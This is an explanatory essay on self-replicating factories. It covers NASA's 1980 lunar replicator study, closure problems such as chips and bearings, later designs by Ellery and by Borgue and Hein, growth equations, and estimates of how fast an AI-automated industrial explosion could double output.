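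According to the appendix, a rigorous proof would list the mass of every element in every structure, robot and device. It would then follow each chemical process to show that the plant could supply those amounts. The team considered this beyond the scope of the study.

The case for parts is much weaker. According to *Appendix 5F*, to prove it the team would have to list every part in the factory, down to the last screw and washer, with the number of each, and then show that the workshop could make them all within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a very simple system, compared with about 10,000 for the whole summer study, including all its other projects.

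The team instead listed common machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and wire, and argued that its four processes could make each type. That is reasonable for bolts, but the list also includes gaskets, seals and hoses, which on Earth are usually rubber or plastic, and the four processes mainly shape metal, rock and ceramics. The list omits chips, which may be the hardest parts to make without help from Earth.

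The laser receives more attention. The Moon can supply the carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium that it runs on, and one engineer pointed out that a laser is accurate enough to shape the mirrors for another laser. Even for the laser, the appendix admits to having no satisfactory answer on whether the factory could make and assemble all the parts. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the last section of the team's chapter, nevertheless calls lunar materials and processing methods "probably sufficient" for a factory that can copy itself. The evidence supports this conclusion for the chemical elements, with some doubt about hydrogen, but not for a complete set of parts.

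### What the team recommended

The team wanted NASA to start its step-by-step development plan at once, in a laboratory. The first robot's copy would have to build another copy, which the team called the fertility test, because a robot might build something that looks right but cannot reproduce. In the last stage, the system would no longer receive even prepared metal and would have to work from raw soil.

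NASA was also advised to pay for research on lunar materials and automated factories, and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. The remaining recommendations were for studies of factories in orbit and on other planets, and of the social, political and military consequences.

The timetable seemed less fanciful in 1980 than it does now. The Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant with only 100 staff, where robots would build other robots. *Appendix 5F* predicted that the automation for the lunar workshop could be ready in 10 to 20 years if someone paid for it.

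NASA published the factory design as *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), but nobody made the inventory of parts, which would have cost little compared with a Moon landing. Freitas and Merkle report that von Tiesenhausen asked the agency for a further study of how to achieve closure, apparently without result. Charles Rosen, a leading robotics researcher, tried to interest the National Science Foundation in self-replicating robots and also failed.

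### Tests on lunar soil

Engineers have made more progress with individual steps, usually on simulated lunar soil, which is powdered rock from Earth with a similar composition. *Appendix 5E* cites a preliminary trial in 1981 that successfully separated minerals with a voltage.

Most later work has aimed to extract oxygen, which makes up about 40 percent of the soil by weight. Removing it leaves metal behind. In the 1990s, NASA scientists heated real soil from the Apollo missions in hydrogen and obtained a few percent of its weight as oxygen. In 2020, researchers at the University of Glasgow and the British company Metalysis extracted much more from simulated soil by passing a current through it in a bath of molten salt at 950°C. This removed 96 percent of the oxygen in about 50 hours and left a powder of mixed metal alloys. In 2023, a NASA team extracted oxygen from simulated soil in a vacuum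 chamber, using a laser in place of concentrated sunlight.

These results make the chemistry look more secure than it did in 1980, and the molten-salt method does not need hydrofluoric acid. But these were small tests in equipment made by ordinary industry, and the NASA factory would have to process about 11 tons of soil a day on average. A mixture of alloys would also have to be separated into the pure metals that the workshop needs. Companies are now working on larger versions. Helios and Sierra Space contributed to a chapter on lunar mining, and CisLunar Industries to one on metals, in a guide to a future lunar economy from Air University Press.

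The shortage of hydrogen may be less serious than the NASA team feared. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported that they had heated soil from the Chang'e-5 mission and obtained 51 to 76 milligrams of water per gram, formed from hydrogen that the solar wind had left in the minerals. That is over a hundred times as much hydrogen as the 1980 design assumed. The result differs so much from older soil analyses that it needs to be repeated on other samples before anyone bases a factory design on it.

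Solar cells are the most complicated product so far. Blue Origin, the American rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had made working cells from simulated lunar soil by melting it and using an electric current to separate out iron, aluminium and very pure silicon. If true, this is the best evidence yet that a lunar factory could copy its own power supply, but it rests on the company's own account.

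Felix Lang and colleagues at the University of Potsdam used an easier method to make solar cells in 2025. They melted simulated lunar soil into glass and coated it with perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light. The perovskite would come from Earth, but the layer is so thin that the team expected to ship about 99 percent less weight than if they sent finished cells. The remaining 1 percent would be hard to replace on the Moon because perovskites of this kind usually contain iodine, and the NASA study's table lists only two parts of iodine per billion in lunar soil.

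## The steps and parts that are hardest to do without Earth

Iodine is only one of the small needs that are hard to meet without Earth. The metallurgist Peter Marinko argues in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) that the last few percent of closure may be most of the work. Designers usually plan to send the missing semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation from Earth because they are so hard to make.

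The machines that make such parts can weigh far more than the parts. Suppose a 100-ton factory contains 100 kilograms of chips and makes everything else, so it is 99.9 percent closed by mass. If the equipment for making chips weighs 200 tons, closing the last 0.1 percent triples the factory's mass.

Marinko asks for a flowsheet for turning asteroid rock into finished iron parts without supplies from Earth, and he knows of none. A flowsheet is a plan that gives the quantities and conditions at every stage. His essay has no calculations, and most of the readers who replied offered ideas rather than figures, but each of his objections is specific enough to check.

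### Ore, metal and furnaces

Mines on Earth concentrate ore before smelting it. They crush the rock and let the heavy grains sink in water, or blow bubbles through a tank so the useful mineral floats up with the froth. An asteroid has too little gravity for grains to sink and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields could sort dry grains, but Marinko points out that nobody has done this on an industrial scale in microgravity, and that fine, charged dust sticks together.

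Several readers replied that some asteroids contain iron and nickel as metal, which a magnet can pick out. This is a good answer for those metals, because the factory would not have to smelt them either. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, by the engineer Alex Ellery, includes a way to separate them. Carbon monoxide turns nickel into a gas at 55°C and atmospheric pressure, cobalt at 150°C and 35 atmospheres, and iron at 175°C and 100 atmospheres. The plant separates the gases by distillation, then reverses the reactions to recover the pure metals and the carbon monoxide.

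The factory also needs aluminium, silicon and magnesium, which are bound to oxygen in rock. Smelters on Earth remove oxygen from most ores with carbon or hydrogen. Lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon. Freeing a ton of iron from its simplest oxide takes about 214 kilograms of carbon, so a plant that used its carbon only once would have to process more than 2,000 tons of soil for each ton of iron. If it recovered 99 percent of the carbon each time, it would need about 21 tons to replace the carbon it lost.

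Carbon is much less scarce in some asteroids. One reader put the organic matter in carbon-rich meteorites at 3 to 5 percent. But the asteroids richest in carbon are generally not the richest in metal, and the two kinds follow different orbits. This is one reason Ellery would put the factory on the Moon and bring asteroid material to it. The Moon's gravity is another. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calls microgravity one of the chief challenges of asteroid mining, because a drill pushes its own machine away from the surface. He suggests a drill modelled on the wood wasp's egg-laying tube, with two halves that take turns gripping and digging, but it would still need an anchor to start.

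Furnaces need linings that withstand heat and molten metal. Marinko sees a chicken-and-egg problem because the linings must themselves be fired in a furnace, but a seed can bring one lined furnace and use it to fire the bricks for the next. The raw materials are available on the Moon. Ellery proposes dissolving a common lunar mineral in hydrochloric acid and heating the product to 400°C to get alumina, which lines many furnaces on Earth. Firing the powder into dense brick takes about 1,600°C. The difficulty is making new linings faster than the old ones wear out, and only long trials with the actual metals and salts could show whether the factory can do so.

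Another reader thought that metal in orbit might not need a lining, because it could float while it melts. Researchers on the International Space Station have melted floating drops of metal a few millimetres across. Melting tons of metal this way would be a big step up, and the method would not work on the Moon, where molten metal falls.

### Wire, bearings and sensors

Nearly all wire on Earth has a plastic coating made from oil or gas. Glass, ceramics and mica also insulate, but Marinko objects that they are heavy and brittle, and that coating fine wire with them requires quite different methods. Readers correctly answered that low voltages need little insulation, and that a chemical plant can make plastics from any source of carbon and hydrogen. Oil is a convenient raw material, but chemists can start from carbon monoxide and hydrogen instead.

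Lunar soil contains so little carbon that a factory on the Moon would have to limit its use of plastic. Polyethylene, the most common plastic, is about 86 percent carbon by weight, so each kilogram would take the carbon from more than 8 tons of soil. Ellery prefers silicone, which has a backbone of silicon and oxygen and tolerates heat and radiation better. It is about 32 percent carbon, so a kilogram would take the carbon from just over 3 tons of soil. He would still use silicone sparingly and hang power lines on porcelain knobs, as electricians did in early wired houses. Knobs would not work inside a motor, where hundreds of turns of wire lie against each other, so the windings would still need a thin coating, such as silicone or glass fibre.

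Bearings let shafts turn smoothly. Manufacturers grind the steel balls inside them to within a thousandth of a millimetre and lubricate them with oil or grease. In a vacuum, ordinary oils evaporate and clean metal surfaces can weld together. Ellery suggests talc as a dry lubricant, which the factory could make from asteroid minerals at 200 to 500°C.

Marinko does not say why a factory could not learn to make precise parts, and making them does not always require a more precise tool. Nineteenth-century engineers made flat plates by working three of them against each other in pairs until all three matched, without a flat plate to start from. A machine with enough time and good measurements could use similar methods. It could also use plain bearings, in which the shaft slides inside a sleeve, wherever speed and load allow.

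Most modern sensors are chips or depend on chips, so they are harder to replace. As substitutes, Ellery proposes quartz for timing circuits and selenium or vacuum tubes for detecting light. Television cameras used tubes for decades, so a robot without chips could still see. But its cameras would be bulky and fragile, and each batch of quartz crystals would take 40 to 80 days to grow under very high pressure.

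### Chips

Silicon is one of the most common elements in rock, but everything else a chip factory uses is in short supply away from Earth. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) attributes much of the complexity of self-replicating probes to semiconductors, and describes the probes as harder to build than habitats for living things. Chipmaking begins in a furnace, where carbon is used to remove the oxygen from silica. The last steps take place in extremely clean rooms, with constant quality checks.

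Refiners purify silicon until it has less than one foreign atom in a billion, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. The chip factory then builds the circuits in layers by repeatedly coating the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projecting a pattern onto it, etching the pattern and adding traces of other elements. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the American Semiconductor Industry Association counted 400 to 1,400 steps, as many as 300 materials and more than 50 types of equipment.

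Marinko gives a figure of "tens of thousands of specialized inputs" but no source for it. The figure is far too high as a count of materials and too low as a count of parts. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that project patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each contains more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers. The newest model weighs about 150 tons, more than the NASA team's entire seed.

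A large chip factory also uses tens of millions of litres of very pure water a day. The hydrogen that the NASA team set aside for water would make about 700 litres a year. Recycling would reduce the need, and a lunar plant would be far smaller, but even a thousandth of the chip factory's use would be tens of thousands of litres a day.

Many steps in chip-making need a vacuum, which space provides. But chip-making also needs chemicals and lenses, and the fine dust that covers the lunar surface could contaminate the chips.

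A lunar factory could manage with old-fashioned chips. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and was made without extreme ultraviolet light. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, announced that he had made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, much of it with second-hand or home-made equipment. He bought his wafers and chemicals, so he skipped the mining and refining, but his work shows that the equipment for making crude chips can be small. A factory that made such chips would have far less computing power than one supplied from Earth, but it might have a realistic chance of copying its chip-making equipment.

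### Ellery's shorter list of parts

Ellery avoids chips altogether and restricts his factory to a few common materials. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (Ellery, 2017) lists what the Moon could supply in place of the usual materials.

| Purpose | Usual material on Earth | Lunar substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | Aluminium, steel, titanium, plastics | Iron and steel |
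| Wiring | Copper, aluminium | Nickel, or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt |
| Insulation | Plastic, glass, ceramics | Glass, ceramics, a little silicone |
| Magnets | Rare-earth magnets | Electromagnets with steel cores |
| Electronics | Chips | Vacuum tubes |
| Lubricants | Oil | Silicone oil |

These substitutes generally make the machines heavier or less efficient. Nickel, for example, has about four times the electrical resistance of copper, so a nickel wire needs about four times the cross-sectional area to do the same job. Ellery's more recent design uses aluminium wire, which conducts much better than nickel, but the factory then has to refine aluminium.

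Ellery calls the chemistry of the factory an industrial ecology, and in *Are There Biomimetic Lessons from Genetic Regulatory Networks* (2021) he compares it to a metabolism, because the waste from one process is the raw material for another. For example, hydrochloric acid breaks down lunar minerals to release silica and the compounds from which the plant makes alumina and magnesia. Some of the acid's chlorine ends up in calcium chloride, which the plant melts to make the bath for the molten-salt process that the Glasgow researchers tried on simulated soil. The plant can turn any surplus calcium chloride back into acid by heating it with water to between 380 and 500°C, at 230 to 580 times atmospheric pressure.

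The plant recycles its carbon in a similar way. The molten-salt process uses up its carbon electrode, because the oxygen combines with the carbon and leaves as gas. The plant turns this gas into methane, then breaks that down at 1,400°C to recover carbon for a new electrode.

The nickel, cobalt and tungsten would come from asteroid metal, either buried under old impact sites or deliberately landed on the Moon. Ellery uses chemical reactions to make a good case that the main elements can be recycled, and he cites experiments from 2024 that extracted silica, alumina and aluminium metal from simulated soil. But chemical equations can't show how much chlorine a real plant would leak or how long its pipes would last. Hot acid at hundreds of atmospheres attacks most metals, so the step that recovers the chlorine might wear out the plant. Marinko's flowsheet would have to include these losses.

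The factory also needs a lot of energy. Ellery assumes 2 megawatts for each 20-ton factory module, about six times as much per ton as the NASA team's nominal figure. A solar array 100 metres square could supply this in full sunlight, but he prefers nuclear reactors that run through the lunar night on local thorium. A reactor would need fuel processing, a graphite core and a high-pressure cooling system, which are awkward to add to a design that depends on keeping the list of parts short.

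The most practical part of Ellery's work concerns electric motors, which drive nearly every robot and machine tool. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) treats printing motors from basic materials as the key to a lunar replicator. By 2017 his group had built motors with printed cores of iron particles in plastic, and a flat motor whose coils were printed rather than wound, but people still did the assembly. That year he estimated that a working prototype, similar to RepRap but able to make its own metal parts, motors and electronics, was six years away. In 2022 he still described the technology as under development.

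### Borgue and Hein's stock of parts

The other option is to bring some parts from Earth. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft of about 70 kilograms that would make copies of its mechanical parts from asteroid material. Its printer would squeeze out a paste of metal powder and an organic binder, then heat the paste to fuse the metal. This printer weighs 5 kilograms and uses 50 watts, while one that melts metal powder with a laser would weigh more than 100 kilograms and use about a kilowatt. A robot arm would collect the asteroid material and later assemble the finished parts.

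Computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and other electronics would come from Earth. The first probe would carry a stock of them and put one set in each copy, so copying would end when the stock ran out. Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate about 70 percent of its mass, or 47 kilograms, and that the other 23 kilograms would come from the stock.

Even the 70 percent looks too high. The 47 kilograms consist of the whole mining module (40 kilograms), the whole printer (5 kilograms) and 2 kilograms of structure. But according to the paper's list of parts, the wiring and the electrical parts of the motors in both machines would also come from Earth.

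This affects whether the probe is worth building. An ordinary probe, which needs no mining or printing equipment, would weigh 25 kilograms. The self-replicating probe starts 45 kilograms heavier and has to make up the difference by needing less freight for each copy. Borgue and Hein calculate that it becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 copies, or after 7 if it can replicate 75 percent of its mass. With 23 kilograms of supplied parts, however, each copy saves only 2 kilograms over an ordinary probe, and it takes about 23 copies to break even. If the wiring and motor parts add another 2 kilograms, the saving disappears and the probe never breaks even.

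Borgue and Hein count only launch costs, and they admit that a self-replicating probe might cost more to develop. It would be useful mainly as a test of mining and manufacturing in space. The probe keeps modern computing power but can never grow beyond its stock. Ellery's factory would be independent of Earth if all its chemical loops worked, but its machines would be heavier and its computers much weaker.

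### Could simple electronics run the factory?

Ellery's group has connected two artificial neurons, built as simple analogue circuits, to steer a small rover around obstacles. Ellery proposes making larger networks of this kind from vacuum tubes. Engineers can train a network on an ordinary computer, then fix its settings permanently in the hardware. As of 2017, the group had not printed any electronics.

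Circuits like these could probably handle routine control, such as opening valves, timing a furnace and moving an arm along a fixed path. The Apollo guidance computer, which helped astronauts land on the Moon, used about 5,600 simple logic gates.

Managing the whole factory is much harder. Ellery himself says in his 2022 paper that a self-replicating interstellar probe needs a high degree of intelligence on board, including image processing, planning and the ability to learn. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies the main challenge for such an AI as adapting the probe's design to whatever resources it finds. Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that weak AI was the most important constraint on their design. AI has improved enormously since then, but on the kind of chips that would be hardest to make in a lunar factory.

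A language model with 10 billion weights (adjustable numbers), which is small by present standards, needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or piece of a word. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do 5,000 additions a second. At that speed, the model would take about 46 days to produce each word.

Ellery's analogue networks would be much faster because all their neurons work at once. But each weight would need at least one physical component, and a factory that made one component a second would take more than 300 years to make 10 billion. A printer that made millions of tiny components at a time would be much quicker, but it would involve many of the same problems as a chip factory. Tubes also burn out, so the network would need spares.

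A factory might not need a language model to run it, and nobody knows the smallest AI that could. Ellery also argues that a simple replicator could build more complicated machines, so vacuum tubes might be only the first stage. Industry on Earth progressed from tubes to chips, but this took a great many engineers decades of work. A factory run by tubes would need help from people, or from an AI on Earth, to do the same.

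The easiest solution is to send the chips from Earth. A typical server for AI work, with eight powerful processors, weighs about 130 kilograms and uses about 10 kilowatts. If each 100-ton factory had one imported server and everything else were made locally, closure would be almost 99.9 percent. A 100-ton shipment of servers would supply about 770 factories. Starting from one factory, the population would reach that number in fewer than ten doublings and then could not grow without another shipment.

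## How fast a self-copying industry could grow

A stock of imported chips that lasts for ten doublings could run out in ten years or in three centuries, depending on how much new equipment the factories make each year and how much of the old equipment wears out.

### Output and wear

Let M be the mass of a self-replicating system, p the mass of new equipment that each ton of it makes in a year, and d the share of it that wears out in a year. The mass then changes at the rate

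dM/dt = (p − d)M

If p and d stay constant, the mass after t years is M₀e^((p − d)t), where M₀ is the mass of the seed. It has doubled when e^((p − d)t) = 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / (p − d)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. On the NASA team's assumption that its lunar factory makes its own weight in equipment in two calendar years, p is 0.5. Without wear, the factory would double in about 1.4 years. If a tenth of its equipment wore out each year, it would take 1.7 years, and if four-tenths did, almost seven. If half wore out, the factory would only replace its losses. If more than half did, it would shrink towards nothing, however hard it worked.

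The equation assumes that new equipment starts work as soon as it exists, which is why it gives 1.4 years where the NASA team expected two. In practice, machines sit in half-built factories for L years first. Ignoring wear, the growth rate g then satisfies g = pe^(−gL). With p = 1, a system doubles in 0.7 years without a delay, 1.1 years with a nine-month delay and 1.6 years with a two-year delay. Better machines only partly offset a long delay. With a two-year delay, raising p tenfold cuts the doubling time only from 1.6 years to about 0.6.

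### A limited supply of vitamins

The equation also assumes that the supply of everything the system needs grows along with it. Suppose that a 100-ton seed doubles every year and has 96 percent closure, so vitamins from Earth make up 4 percent of all new equipment. After ten doublings it weighs 102,400 tons, and the 102,300 tons it added required 4,092 tons of vitamins, about 41 times the mass of the seed.

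Now suppose rockets can deliver at most 100 tons of vitamins a year. The limit has no effect for the first five years, because the system needs only 64 tons in the fifth. In the sixth it would need 128 tons, so from then on it can add only 100 / 0.04 = 2,500 tons of new equipment a year.

| Years | Mass with unlimited vitamins, tons | Mass with at most 100 tons of vitamins a year, tons |
|---|---|---|
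| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 5,700 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 10,700 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 15,700 |

Growth is no longer exponential, and making the machines work faster would not speed it up. Raising closure from 96 to 98 percent would speed it up, because the same deliveries would then support 5,000 tons of new equipment a year.

Wear makes the limit stricter, because spare parts contain vitamins too. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year and the replacements are also 4 percent vitamins, the system stops growing at 25,000 tons, because repairs use up the whole delivery.

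### Two rough estimates for Earth

Industry on Earth as a whole needs no "vitamins" (parts it can't make itself), but people do much of the work. Several researchers have asked how fast industry could double if AI systems and robots did all the work, which may not be possible.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Davidson and Hadshar describe as rough, uses two methods. The first compares what American factories produce with what they own. In 2022 the factories added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce the value of that equipment and those buildings. (The note prints both figures as billions, evidently by mistake.) Davidson and Hadshar think expert management by AI could make this two to four times faster. They also expect the gain from working day and night to outweigh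 the cost of the robots. They conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

In the growth equation, these figures make p about 0.48. The method leaves out wear, but it also leaves out compounding, since new machines could start making more machines before the two years were up. With wear of 8 percent a year, the equation gives 1.7 years, so the two omissions nearly cancel out. A more serious problem is that factories buy ore, electricity and buildings from other industries, whose equipment is not part of the $5.4 trillion. Many factories also make food, medicines and other things that cannot make machines.

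The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which its owner might spread over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, factory space would have to double every year too, and the factory cost per robot would be about ten times as high.

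Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace paid engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the first. Their main text gives an initial doubling time of around a year, but an appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years".

The note also extrapolates to much faster growth. Manufacturers usually cut their costs as they gain experience, and Davidson and Hadshar guess from past data that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They suggest that the ultimate limit for machines is a doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

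They also check whether the Earth would run out of room first. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, as people do, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is more than 10,000 for every living person and a billion times the number of humanoids that had been built. Extending the cost trends that far gives doubling times between a few days and less than a second. No factory could double in under a second, so the trends are a poor guide that far out. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double very fast, but calls the analogy with animals weak evidence about AI.

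### Binder's calculation from input-output tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the whole supply chain, using input-output tables that record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aircraft, for example, shows how many cents of aluminium, electricity and machining go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Other tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

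A made-up economy with two industries shows how such tables give a growth rate. Suppose a ton of machinery can make either a ton of steel or a ton of new machinery in a year, and making a ton of machinery uses up a ton of steel. Making a ton of machinery a year then takes two tons of machinery, one in the machine shop and one in the steel mill, so p is 0.5, not the 1 you would get by counting only the machine shop. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, the economy doubles in 1.7 years.

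Binder does this for 398 American industries at once, using tables for 2017. He looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate g without any running short:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow. Von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain.

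Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the full calculation. It assumes that machines can do every job but that technology otherwise stays as it is. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. One AI server replaces about 130 workers. That figure depends on the human brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

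The series then adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in years.

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep their current hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Twice the equipment for mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
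| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives his headline figure of roughly a year. The result is not specific to the United States. With free labour and current hours, doubling times in 16 rich countries with usable data ranged from 1 to 1.8 years.

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume, which is hard to predict from economic theory because such an economy would be so unlike any other. Binder's article gives a simpler case in which people consume half the output and the economy doubles every 20 months. He expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high.

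The calculation is more sensitive to the cost of robots and computers than Binder suggests in his article. He writes that a tenfold increase in that cost would not affect the growth rate significantly, but in his series it lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when plants run day and night. That difference is significant, although growth would still be extremely fast compared with any real economy.

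Chips could be a bigger problem. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to matter much, though he admitted that he had not investigated in detail and that a larger category could hide a shortage. The reader has a point, because an industry's share of spending can mislead just as closure by mass can. The tables also cannot show how quickly ASML could increase its output of lithography machines.

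Work that only people can do would limit growth in the same way as a fixed delivery of vitamins. Binder argues that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, people freed from those tasks could do the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If they had not, a fixed number of workers would limit further growth.

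### Getting from today's economy to the fastest one

The yearly doubling applies to an economy already built for growth, and no country has such an economy. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but would make up 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore calculates how long the change would take if a planner directed all investment towards growth without letting living standards fall.

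Binder measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. The first doubling takes longer because the economy starts with too little capacity for making machines. This part of the calculation also assumes full automation from the first day, so it leaves out the years companies would spend learning to use the robots.

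The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months using only methods that already exist or once did. Factories without people would not need offices, for example, and could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In the growth equation, cheaper machines raise both p and d. This trade-off is worthwhile in a fast-growing economy because a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger industry. But nobody has designed this equipment, and Binder says he is unsure how much cheaper manufacturers could make it.

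The tables are real data and the arithmetic on them is sound, but the calculation extrapolates from one year's purchases by industries staffed by people to an economy without people that is many times larger. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is, which seems a fair reading.

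### How many robots people can make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of five kinds factories make now.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
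| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid figure, which seems to support the fastest forecasts. Output started from almost nothing, and customers buy most humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work. Robotic arms are a better example because factories depend on them, and they have the slowest growth in the table. All of these growth rates are for products that people make, so they do not measure how fast robots could copy themselves.

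A sudden rise in demand could speed up production. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. After Russia invaded Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells went from roughly flat to growing 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière conclude from such cases that the output of arms, drones and wheeled robots might double every 10 to 16 months. They are unsure whether wartime is a good comparison, since governments can order whole industries to change what they make, but demand for a robot that could replace a worker might exceed any wartime demand.

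The nearest bottleneck for humanoids is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at the joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, including six of a type called planetary. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none were used for anything else. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so the shortage is still some way off.

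Reducers are an example of a vitamin that could limit the growth of robots on Earth. If their supply stayed at 3 million a year, the number of robots could increase by at most 500,000 a year, however many robots worked in the factories. If each robot lasted five years, the population would level off at 2.5 million. But reducers are easier to make than chips, because their parts have to be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres and they do not need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

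Factories also take time to build. A new one takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's giant plant in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

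Denain and Rivière combine these limits to forecast humanoid production after a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures are also extrapolations, but they cover three years and assume known parts.

Binder's model passes 20 million robots about four years after full automation, which he considers broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's result. But the two start from different assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, though they expect such robots to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. Binder starts when machines can already do everything. The Epoch figures are therefore a better guide to the first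 few years, and they don't support the claim that yearly doubling would continue after that.

### Ore, energy and heat

Each doubling of industry requires roughly as much metal as all earlier growth put together. Iron and aluminium are plentiful enough, but copper is the common metal most likely to run short. People have mined about 800 million tons of it, nearly all still in use, and an economy twice the size would need about as much again. The ore miners dig has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would have to mine ore with 0.15 percent copper, which would take 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of copper as today.

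When rock contains less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through it instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If the industry doubled every year, the world would be close to that point in little more than three years. Growth might continue after that, because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, although motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger.

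Oil would run out sooner. Binder calculates that the remaining oil could support an economy twice the present size but not five times. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, so the real doubling time would be longer.

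Energy also limits growth, because a power source takes time to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this takes about 1.6 years for solar power with present technology, counting the energy used throughout its supply chain. An economy that ran on this solar power could not double in less than 1.1 years, even if everything else were free.

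Binder then describes a much lighter solar power system with panels designed to last one year instead of 25. With storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. After he allows for the factories and the time to build them, the system could double in 16 days. This is the most speculative estimate in the series. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present energy use. It also does not show whether factories could make robots and chips at the same pace.

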